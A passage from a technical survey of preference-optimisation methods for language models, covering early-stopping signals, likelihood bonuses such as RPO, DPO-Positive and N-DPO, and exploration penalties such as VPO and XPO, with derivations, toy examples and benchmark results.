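The likelihood of preferred answers can fall moderately while the model improves, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the ten most likely next tokens instead.

The first sign is that the entropy over these tokens stops rising and starts to fall. Suppose the probabilities of three tokens, the first from the preferred answer, start at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, move to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and end at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The preferred token loses probability throughout, but the entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.52 bits and then falls to 0.57. Probability first spreads across the alternatives, then concentrates on a different token. Under DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability often peaked at the same time.

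The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the ten tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while quality declined. Probability was shifting to tokens outside the top ten, which makes sampling more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues suggest using both signs for early stopping. Neither has a universal threshold, since a broad distribution is appropriate for some requests, such as one for a random number.

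Neither sign covers everything that preference training can damage. In the experiments of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a likelihood bonus largely prevented preferred answers from losing probability, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target. The paper did not test the same objective without the bonus, so it does not show how much worse the losses would have been. It also cites a comparison by Li (2026) of 20 DPO variants, none of which outperformed the original after a correction for multiple comparisons.

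## Rewarding likelihood on a reference dataset

If preferred answers lose probability during training, an obvious remedy is to add a bonus for their likelihood. Several teams had done this before Liu and colleagues derived the bonus from a pessimistic treatment of the reward. They call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

### From a pessimistic reward to a supervised loss

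Write L_D(r) for the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward r on the preference dataset. Many rewards fit a finite dataset about equally well, and RPO judges each policy by the one that flatters it least. An imaginary adversary picks the reward that minimises

L_D(r) + η ( E_π[r(x, y)] − E_base[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ),

where η sets the strength of the pessimism and E_base averages over answers from a baseline policy, π_base. The designer then looks for the policy whose minimum is highest. A policy gains nothing by favouring an answer outside the comparisons, because the adversary can lower that answer's score without fitting the data any worse.

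The baseline is needed because comparisons do not determine the reward's overall level. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without changing the fit to the comparisons, and we would learn nothing about the policy from that. The baseline policy has the same role as the calibration distribution π_cal in Mei and colleagues' method.

In this form, the problem needs a new adversarial reward for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the two steps, so that the policy responds to the reward. For a fixed reward, the best response is the solution of the KL-regularised objective, whose value is the average of β log Z_r(x), where Z_r is the normalising sum for reward r. What remains is a minimisation over rewards alone:

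L_D(r) + η E_base[β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y)].

The last step is the rearrangement behind DPO. If π_r is the optimal policy for r, then r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r, and the bracket becomes −β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The part with π_ref is a constant, and Z_r cancels from L_D as usual. Writing π for π_r gives

L_RPO = L_DPO + ηβ E_base[−log π(y|x)].

The added term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning on the baseline answers.

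The two reward models fit the toy record equally well, but RPO favours the one that scores c at 0, as Mei and colleagues' pessimistic fitting does.

### A change of direction

Let s = σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), which is the factor by which DPO weights a pair. If the baseline answers are the preferred answers, an RPO step on one pair follows

β[(s + η) ∇log π(y_w|x) − s ∇log π(y_l|x)].

With η = 0, this is the DPO step. For a single pair, β can't change the step's direction, and across a batch it only shifts weight between pairs. A positive η makes the weights on the two gradients unequal. This imbalance grows during training because s shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly, while η stays the same.

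In the earlier example, where the two gradients have lengths of 1 and 1.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, DPO lowers the likelihood of both answers. With the bonus, the preferred answer becomes more likely if η/s is above 0.08, and the rejected answer still becomes less likely if η/s is below 0.33. At the start of training s is 0.5, so η has to lie between 0.04 and 0.17. As s falls, this range shrinks until the same η is above it, and the bonus starts to raise the likelihood of the rejected answer as well.

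Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005. According to the formula, that is too small to keep the preferred answer in this example from losing probability until its implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by about 2.7.

The example with "No", "Never" and "Yes" on a shared axis is harder still. With β = 0.1, minimising the RPO loss gives "Yes" nearly all the probability at η = 0.005, 35% at η = 1 and 19% at η = 10. Even at η = 10, the average true reward is 0.64, below the reference policy's 0.675. The bonus limits the shift towards "Yes", but it can't adjust the words' probabilities independently because the parameters link them.

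### What the guarantee assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that RPO competes with any policy π* that the data cover well. Their measure of coverage uses the error e of a candidate reward, meaning the true reward minus the candidate:

C(π*) = sup over r of (E_π*[e] − E_base[e]) / √(E_D[(e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂))²]),

or zero if that is negative. The denominator is the candidate's typical error on the gaps between compared answers. The numerator is its error on the gap between π* and the baseline. C(π*) is small if a reward that fits the comparisons must also be roughly right about how much better π* is than the baseline.

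With n comparisons, and with η and β both proportional to 1/√n, the shortfall in average true reward satisfies, with high probability,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ [(1 + e^R)² (C(π*)² + 1) ι + KL(π*‖π_ref)] / √n,

where rewards lie between 0 and R, and ι grows slowly with the size of the class of reward models. Like the bound for χPO, this one is too loose to guide how much data to collect. On a new set of prompts the bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a prompt's new frequency and its frequency in training.

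The proof also needs the class of reward models to contain the true reward, and preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Swapping the order of the adversary and the policy further requires the class to be compact and, for any two rewards in it and any weighting of them, to contain a third reward that gives the adversary a value at least as low as the weighted average against every policy. Linear rewards over a bounded set of weights satisfy this. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since the average of two such networks is usually not a network of the same size. The theory therefore gives a reason to use the term, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome of any particular training run.

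In the toy problem, coverage depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose π* always answers a. If the baseline is the preferred answer, which is also a, the numerator is zero for every reward and coverage is perfect. If the baseline is a sample from the reference policy, 10% of its answers are c. No comparison limits the error on c, so C(π*) is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. Liu and colleagues require at least that the data cover the baseline, so they use the preferred answers as the baseline.

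### Which answers to reward

With the preferred answer as the baseline, the RPO loss in the toy problem is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β) − ηβ log π(a).

Any policy that never answers b minimises the first part, but only a policy that always answers a, with π(a) = 1, minimises the second. That policy is therefore the only one that minimises both, for any positive η. The theory's bounded rewards give a less extreme result. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the best policy answers a with 69% probability.

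Liu and colleagues mention answers from the initial model as another possible baseline. For β = η = 1, the minima compare as follows:

| Reference dataset | a | b | c | Average true reward | Same, if the annotator had picked b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | any share above 0 | 0 | the rest | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Preferred answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Samples from the reference policy | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

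The last column matters because an annotator would pick b 38% of the time. When that happens, the bonus on the preferred answer commits the policy to b and leaves it worse than the reference policy. So RPO is pessimistic about unseen answers but relies heavily on the labels. It still averages 0.81 over both outcomes, compared with 0.70 for the bonus on reference samples.

Rewarding likelihood on reference samples keeps c at exactly its reference probability, whatever the values of β and η. This stops probability from shifting to unseen answers, but it does not lower the probability that the reference policy already gives to a bad answer. The method suits a designer who trusts the starting model more than the annotators.

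### Forward and reverse KL

For answers drawn from a distribution q, the supervised loss splits into two parts:

−E_q[log π(y|x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖π).

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the policy, so a likelihood bonus minimises KL(q‖π), usually called the forward KL. RLHF penalises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's own answers. The forward KL needs only the texts in the dataset, so offline training can compute it without sampling from the policy.

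Reverse and forward KL penalise different faults. Suppose an answer that exploits the reward has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference policy, and the trained policy raises this to 10%, scaling down all other answers. The reverse KL from the reference policy is then 1.75, and it would be 22.7 if the answer had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The forward KL is 0.11 in both cases, because it reflects only the 10% fall in the probability of the other answers.

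Forgetting gives the opposite result. If a kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and training makes it a million times rarer, the reverse KL is about 0.001. It can't go much higher, because it is an average over the trained policy's own answers, which almost never include this kind. The forward KL is about 0.013 and grows without limit as the answers get rarer.

A likelihood bonus therefore protects well against losing what the dataset contains but does little to prevent a specific exploit. It doesn't replace the KL penalty when a separate reward model supplies the scores. In RPO, the policy itself defines the reward, and the bonus works by selecting among rewards that fit the data.

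### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

InstructGPT's developers were worried about forgetting. Their variant of PPO, called PPO-ptx, maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + γ E_pretrain[log π(z)],

where z is a piece of pretraining text. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes.

The pretraining text contains none of the answers that annotators compared, so this term would have no effect in the toy problem. It works only through parameters that different tasks share. For the same reason, it provides little information about which answers are good, and adding it barely changed labellers' preferences for InstructGPT's answers.

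The InstructGPT team also tried a stronger KL penalty for the same protection. Raising β to 100 times its default value lowered the reward considerably and still did not restore performance on DROP and SQuAD, two reading-comprehension datasets. PPO-ptx reduced the decline in performance on these datasets, but the model still performed worse than the original GPT-3 on both and on translation.

The difference between the two KLs is a likely explanation. The KL penalty compares the policies only on answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. If few of these prompts resemble a DROP question, the policy can lose the skill with little increase in the penalty, however large β is.

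### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues (2024) introduced DPO-Positive (DPOP) after seeing preferred answers lose probability on pairs of nearly identical texts. They put the correction inside the DPO loss:

−log σ( β[ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − λ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x))) ] ).

The new term is zero while the preferred answer is at least as probable as under the reference policy. Below that level, the weight on raising the preferred answer's probability becomes 1 + λ, while the weight on lowering the rejected answer's probability stays at 1. In the earlier example of two policies with the same DPO loss of 0.37, DPOP with λ = 1 leaves the loss unchanged for the policy that raised the preferred answer's probability and increases the loss to 0.80 for the policy that lowered it.

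Because DPOP's correction is inside the sigmoid, a wide enough gap can outweigh it. In the toy problem, a policy that gives b no probability brings the DPOP loss to zero however little it gives a, as with DPO. The RPO term is outside the sigmoid, so it still applies however wide the gap is. In practice, DPOP training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so a large λ still has a considerable effect.

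Pal and colleagues used DPOP to train Smaug-72B, the first open model to average more than 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard used multiple-choice questions and school mathematics and did not measure the quality of open-ended answers.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

In mathematics, a designer can build a reference dataset from the policy's own correct solutions. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled many worked solutions to each problem and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length, then repeated the process with the new model.

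They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and measured accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the supervised loss, one round | 73.1% |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6% |

The two one-round results differ only in the likelihood bonus, so the bonus accounts for the 11-point difference between them. This is by far the clearest benefit among the experiments described here, and it fits the earlier argument that displacement does most harm where few answers are correct. Accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on the harder problems in MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, but those gains include the effect of DPO itself.

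The dataset has two advantages over most preference data. Checking solutions against the known answer removes most bad ones, and the policy already gives the remaining solutions with reasonable probability, so the bonus does not train it to imitate an unfamiliar style. However, a solution can still reach the right answer by faulty steps, and the bonus rewards those steps too.

### Keeping the total for a pair constant

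A bonus on preferred answers keeps pushing even when nothing has gone wrong. Im and colleagues instead try to keep constant the combined likelihood of the two answers in a pair. Write π̄(y|x) for π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Their penalty is

λ [ log( (π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]².

They add this penalty to a version of DPO that uses the same length-normalised likelihoods and call the result N-DPO. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers have mean token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 under the reference policy. A policy that moves them to 0.6 and 0.3 keeps the total at 0.9 and incurs no penalty. Moving them to 0.4 and 0.2 ranks the pair just as well but incurs a penalty of 0.16λ.

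If the total has fallen, the gradient raises the likelihood of both answers, and if it has risen, the gradient lowers both. The term therefore acts as a likelihood bonus in the first case and a likelihood penalty in the second. In the toy problem, where every answer is one token long, the term gives answer *a* a probability of 90%, *b* 0% and *c* its original 10%. The average true reward is 0.90, but it would be 0.45 if the annotator had picked *b*.

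N-DPO conserves a total of length-normalised likelihoods, which for long answers is not a probability. Im and colleagues normalise by length because whole-answer probabilities are so sensitive to small changes in token probability. If the mean token probability of a 200-token answer falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the answer becomes 57 times less likely, but the penalty hardly changes. A good deal of probability can therefore still move to unseen answers.

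They argue that the least likely tokens dominate the gradient, so the penalty mainly corrects the outliers that cause much of the displacement. The gradient of log π contains a factor of 1/π, but the derivative of the final softmax contains a factor of π that cancels it. The gradient with respect to a token's own logit is therefore proportional to 1 − π, which is only about 11% larger for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ than for one with a probability of 0.1.

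The measurements are mixed as well. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the worst token in an answer typically lost about 10 log units under DPO and clearly less under N-DPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, losses were larger under N-DPO than under DPO, at 6.0 versus 4.1 log units for the average outlier and 40.3 versus 22.6 for the worst token. The N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate of the DPO runs, which may explain the larger losses.

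### Results on chat benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model on a mixture of 7,000 preference pairs, with preferred answers as the reference dataset:

| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
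| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

In comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. The standard error is about four points, so both results are consistent with a tie. The log-probability of preferred answers stayed notably higher under RPO for both models. On mathematics, science questions and programming, RPO with a length-averaged likelihood term did as well as DPO or better.

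Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found little benefit from adding a supervised loss. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with five weights for this loss, from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 worked best. At that weight, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of pairs in which the policy gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood rose from 55.9% to 56.3%. Because they chose the weight using AlpacaEval 2.0, the gain in length-controlled win rate is probably somewhat inflated.

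They got higher win rates, 28.8% and 28.5%, with HyPO, their own change to DPO. When the reference policy favours the rejected answer in a pair, HyPO treats the reference policy as neutral. On such pairs, ordinary DPO's training signal weakens as soon as the policy improves on the reference policy, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. A likelihood bonus does not address that problem directly.

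Im and colleagues found large losses. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one pass and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The figures in brackets are average changes from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, in points:

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
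| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with supervised loss | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

Llama collapsed under the supervised loss, although the same kind of term did no harm in the other two studies. Its implicit reward ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A bonus weighted heavily enough to overwhelm the preference loss could have this effect. Im and colleagues list the settings they tried for DPO and N-DPO but not for the supervised loss or DPO-Positive. They also report two different win rates for the supervised run on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4% and 93.5%. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence against the supervised loss and DPO-Positive.

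The comparison of N-DPO with DPO is better supported, but the new term accounts for only part of the gain. Im and colleagues describe the improvement on Llama as more than 20%, but the win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative increase of 15%. When they kept the length normalisation and set λ to zero, the win rate on Llama was 28.5%, compared with 29.4% with the term. The term therefore added 0.9 points on Llama, and it added 1.9 on Mistral and 0.7 on OLMo. These runs differ from those in the main comparison, where N-DPO scored 25.0% on Llama.

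They also added the term to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy. Win rates fell slightly on Mistral and by 1.2 points on Llama. On OLMo the win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, but the average drop on the knowledge and reasoning tests grew from 0.7 to 4.8 points.

The most consistent benefit of these terms in chat is that they preserve the model's abilities. With DPO-Positive, all three models ended with higher average test scores than they started with, though their answers either barely improved or got worse. The supervised loss had its best test results on Mistral, where it also lost more than half of DPO's gain in win rate.

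### When the dataset is poor or narrow

As the weight on the bonus grows, the policy approaches the distribution of the reference dataset, and so does the quality of its answers. A preferred answer can still be bad, because it is only better than the answer it was paired with. In Razin and colleagues' safety data, both answers in some pairs complied with an unsafe request, and a bonus on the preferred one makes compliance more likely. This may be part of why the bonus raised refusals less than filtering the data did.

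Preference data also become outdated. As *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* notes, the answers in UltraFeedback come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4. The bonus needs only the text of these answers, not GPT-4's probabilities, which nobody outside OpenAI can read. But a recent model may already write better answers than many of those in the dataset, and the bonus then pulls it back towards those weaker answers.

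The chat results only partly fit this explanation. The term helped in Liu and colleagues' Mistral experiment, which started from a weak model, and hurt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was stronger. But it also hurt OLMo, the weakest starting model. The weight on the term probably mattered at least as much as the age of the data.

Rewarding likelihood on a narrow dataset also discourages varied answers. Most preference datasets give one preferred answer per prompt, and if each answer had its own parameters, the supervised loss would be lowest when the policy gave that answer every time. Shared parameters and short training prevent such memorisation, but the loss still favours one wording among many good ones. This does little harm to proofs but more to stories, which is a reason to give the likelihood reward a small weight on open-ended data. Shi and colleagues' finding that win probability peaks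 at intermediate likelihoods also supports a small weight.

Long answers can also dominate the bonus, since a 400-token answer contributes about twice the gradient of a 200-token one. Pang and colleagues remove this imbalance by dividing by length.

### Use in released models

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO with an added supervised loss on preferred answers, weighted at 0.2, and cites Pang and colleagues. The developers wanted to preserve the answers' formatting and stop preferred answers from losing probability. *InternVL3* (2025), on a family of models that read images as well as text, combines a DPO loss, a loss on the quality of individual answers and a supervised loss on the preferred answer. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), on reasoning, adds the supervised loss to DPO to stabilise training.

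Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a successor to PPO-ptx, also called PTX, that adds a loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples to reinforcement learning. The loss is meant to keep the model from forgetting these examples and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. Because it uses selected examples instead of raw pretraining text, it helps protect quality as well as general ability. Lambert lists both pretraining gradients in reinforcement learning and next-token accuracy in DPO among the tools for controlling optimisation.

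These reports are good evidence that developers find the terms worth using, but weak evidence of how much the terms contribute. Llama 3, InternVL3 and Kimi K2 each included many changes, and any of those changes could account for a gain in the finished model.

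## Penalising likelihood to encourage exploration

A likelihood bonus keeps the policy close to existing answers. This can hurt online training, because the best answer may be one the policy almost never gives. In May 2024, three teams published methods that turn the bonus into a penalty. These methods lower the policy's log-probability on familiar answers, so that more of its samples and more of the annotators' judgements go to unfamiliar ones.

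### How long passive sampling can take

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that developers have used iterative online RLHF for systems such as Claude and Llama, and that exploration is usually passive, relying only on the policy's randomness.

Xie and colleagues prove that such passive exploration can take exponentially long. Their example is the toy problem with c removed and a made very rare. The rewards are 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and the reference policy gives a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), or about four in a million at β = 0.01. The best policy nevertheless gives a almost every time, because moving all the probability to a adds a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 0.125 but raises the reward by 0.5.

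Online DPO starts from the reference policy and samples two answers, which are almost certainly both b. Comparing b with itself adds log 2 to the DPO loss of every policy. The data therefore give no reason to change, and the next round starts from the same place. The first a arrives after 1/(2ε) rounds on average, which is also the number in the theorem:

| β | Reference probability of a | Rounds, ½ exp(1/(8β)) |
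|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |

With a probability of about 37%, every policy from these rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best policy on the KL-regularised objective. Offline and iterative DPO fail in the same way.

The result depends on the size of β relative to the rewards. If both rewards were ten times larger, β = 0.1 would give the figure in the last row. The example also leaves out generalisation. A real policy might learn from ordinary comparisons that clearer proofs win, and so become more likely to produce a rare good proof before sampling it. The theorem's proof uses a policy class that contains only the reference policy and the best policy, and it breaks ties in favour of the reference policy. The theorem therefore shows that passive exploration can fail badly, but not how often it does so in language models.

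### From an optimistic reward to a likelihood penalty

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), the method of Cen, Mei and colleagues, puts optimism into the fitting of the reward. It chooses the reward that minimises

L(r) − sign · α J*(r),

where L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the comparisons, J*(r) is the reward's value (the best attainable score on the KL-regularised objective), α sets the strength of the term, and the sign is +1 online and −1 offline. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the online version picks one under which some policy could do very well.

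The designer has to fix the reward's offset first, because adding 10 to every reward would raise the value by 10 without changing L(r). Cen and colleagues fix it by setting the average reward under the calibration distribution π_cal to zero.

With the offset fixed, the value becomes a likelihood. As in RPO, the value is the average of β log Z_r(x), and the formula behind DPO gives

β log Z_r(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

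where π_r is the best policy for r. This holds for every answer y, and the left side does not depend on y, so we can average the right side over any distribution of answers. Averaging over π_cal removes r and leaves

J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

A reward thus has a high value when its best policy makes the calibration answers unlikely. The best policy shifts probability away from answers of average reward only if other answers have much higher reward. In the toy problem with c scored at 5 and β = 1, the value was 1.65 for samples from the reference policy, and the best policy lowers the average log-probability of those samples by the same amount.

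Every policy is the best policy for some reward that meets the condition on π_cal. The designer can therefore train the policy directly, on the loss

L_VPO = L_DPO + sign · αβ E_cal[log π(y|x)].

Training minimises this loss. The likelihood term has a positive sign online, so making calibration answers less likely lowers the loss. This makes the term a likelihood penalty, whereas the negative sign used offline makes it a likelihood bonus. If the preferred answers serve as calibration answers, the offline version is the RPO loss, which Liu and colleagues derived from an adversarial formulation.

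### What the calibration distribution decides

Optimism in VPO depends on π_cal. The table gives the values, at β = 1, of the two reward models that fit the toy record equally well:

| π_cal | c scored at 0 | c scored at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the reference policy | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Always b | 0.23 | 2.32 |
| Always c | 0.73 | −2.18 |

With either of the first two choices, optimistic fitting favours c, the answer without any comparisons, but if π_cal always answers c, optimistic fitting avoids c. The term pushes the policy away from the answers π_cal gives and does not measure uncertainty. Two answers equally common under π_cal receive the same penalty even if annotators have compared one a thousand times and the other never. Only the preference loss, which grows as comparisons accumulate, distinguishes them.

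In their online experiments with language models, Cen and colleagues used the policy's own rejected answers as π_cal. The theory requires a fixed distribution that does not depend on the algorithm, so this is a departure from it. It also changes what the term does. With s for the weight that DPO gives a pair, a step on one pair now follows

β[s ∇log π(y_w|x) − (s + α) ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Unlike RPO, which puts extra weight on raising the likelihood of the preferred answer, this version of VPO puts extra weight on lowering that of the rejected answer, which could make likelihood displacement worse. In the earlier example, where the gradients have lengths of 1 and 1.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, DPO initially changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to −0.04, compared with −0.15 for this version of VPO with α = 0.1. A policy might also improve simply because training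 penalises bad answers more strongly, and that improvement would be little evidence that exploration helped.

Likelihood penalties, unlike bonuses, can also keep lowering the loss without limit, because a log-probability has no lower bound. In the toy problem, the DPO loss never drops below zero, but αβ log π(b) goes to minus infinity as π(b) approaches zero. The proofs avoid this problem by bounding the rewards or the log-ratios. In practice, Xie and colleagues clip each log-ratio in the penalty at ±500.

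### VPO's guarantee and experiments

Cen and colleagues prove their online result for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of d known features. If the vector of weights has a length of at most C, the total shortfall on the KL-regularised objective after T rounds is at most of the order of

exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT),

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T. However, for C = 1 and β = 0.01, the exponential factor is about 10⁴⁴. Xie and colleagues point out this dependence on β, which is the same kind of dependence that makes passive exploration hopeless in their example. The bound doesn't show that VPO escapes the problem.

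The first experiments used toy problems. One had ten possible answers with random rewards between 0 and 1, and each round added five comparisons. Over 50 runs, VPO with a well-chosen α did slightly worse than ordinary reward fitting for the first 100 rounds and better in the long run. But the reference policy gave every answer a probability of at least about 4%, so there were no rare answers to find. A second problem, with 50 answers and linear rewards, gave a similar result. With the sign reversed for offline training, VPO came consistently closer to the best policy than ordinary fitting.

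For the online test with language models, Cen and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XXS to summarise Reddit posts, with the larger PaLM 2-XS choosing between its answers. They made the penalty proportional to 1/√(1 + steps), so it weakened during training. Compared with online DPO, VPO's win rate over the initial model fluctuated more but ended higher. Of the two strengths they tried, α = 0.1 did better than α = 0.01 against online DPO after 5,000 steps. PaLM 2-XS also judged the win rates during training, so part of the gain may reflect its biases.

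The offline test used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, with Llama-2-Chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL. Each preference pair contained the correct choice and a wrong one, and the likelihood bonus went to the correct choice. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after about 1,000 of the 3,000 training steps, while VPO's stayed steady. Much of VPO's advantage may come from ordinary supervised learning, since the bonus trains the model on the correct letter. Comparing VPO with the baselines, DPO and IPO, cannot separate that effect from pessimism.

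### The XPO algorithm

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, uses a penalty of the same form, with answers from the reference policy as the reference dataset. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a new prompt and sample one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Have an annotator pick the better answer and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss, summed over all pairs so far, plus α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ), where ỹᵢ is the reference policy's answer from round i.

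After the last round, the designer keeps whichever policy scores best on the KL-regularised objective.

In the two-answer example, both answers in the first pair are again b, so the DPO loss is the same for the reference policy and the best policy. The penalty favours the policy that gives b less often, so XPO moves to the best policy after one round, whereas online DPO at β = 0.01 may take 134,000 rounds.

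Now suppose the optimism is wrong and a has a reward of 0. XPO still tries a first. But the next pair compares an a from the current policy with a b from the reference policy, and b wins 62% of the time. Each such comparison raises the mistaken policy's DPO loss by about 0.09 relative to the reference policy, while the penalty lowers its total loss by 37.5α. If α is above about 0.0025, the penalty outweighs the added DPO loss in every round and the policy keeps choosing a. With α = 0.0001, the policy goes back to b and retries a in only about 4% of rounds. In the theory, α is proportional to β/√T, so the penalty should be weaker in longer runs.

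In the same case, if both answers came from the current policy, every new pair would compare a with a, and no evidence could correct the mistake. Xie and colleagues report that this kind of sampling can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when the reference policy covers the good answers well. One answer therefore comes from the reference policy, although another fixed policy would also work, as would a random choice among the policies trained so far.

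### What the XPO guarantee assumes

Write J_β for the KL-regularised objective with the true reward and π* for the policy that maximises it. With a suitable α, and with probability at least 1 − δ, XPO's final policy π̂ satisfies

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ).

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and every policy in the class Π has a log-ratio to the reference policy of at most V_max/β in absolute value. The coverability coefficient, C_cov, is the smallest C for which a single distribution μ satisfies π(y|x) ≤ C μ(y|x) for every policy and every answer. It measures how well one distribution can cover all the policies, and the designer doesn't need to know which distribution that is. In the two-answer example, C_cov is at most 2, because μ can be an even mixture of the two policies. Using the reference policy as μ would give a coefficient of about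 268,000 at β = 0.01.

This bound has no factor of exp(1/β), which is its main advance over VPO's. The guarantee covers answers generated token by token. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent π*, and that step 3 finds the exact minimum. The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because the penalty makes the loss non-convex even for very simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect the minimisation to get harder as β shrinks, which is also when deliberate exploration could help most.

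C_cov may also be enormous for a language model. If the class contained every possible policy over answers of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, the coefficient would be about 10⁴⁷⁰. The policies a real network can represent are much more alike, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller this makes the coefficient.

### XPO on a language model

Xie and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and ran three rounds, each with a large batch of pairs that a preference model labelled. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same settings but without the penalty. They also evaluated an earlier model from the same starting point, for which Dong and colleagues had sampled eight answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst. That is an informal way of exploring, and it needs four times as many answers.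 The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and accuracy on GSM8K:

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
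| Best and worst of eight answers | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO starts slightly behind iterative DPO on both chat benchmarks and ends about two points ahead. Exploration should hurt performance early and improve it later, which fits this pattern, but noise could also produce it. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between training runs with different random seeds. Sampling eight answers did better than XPO on two of the three benchmarks.

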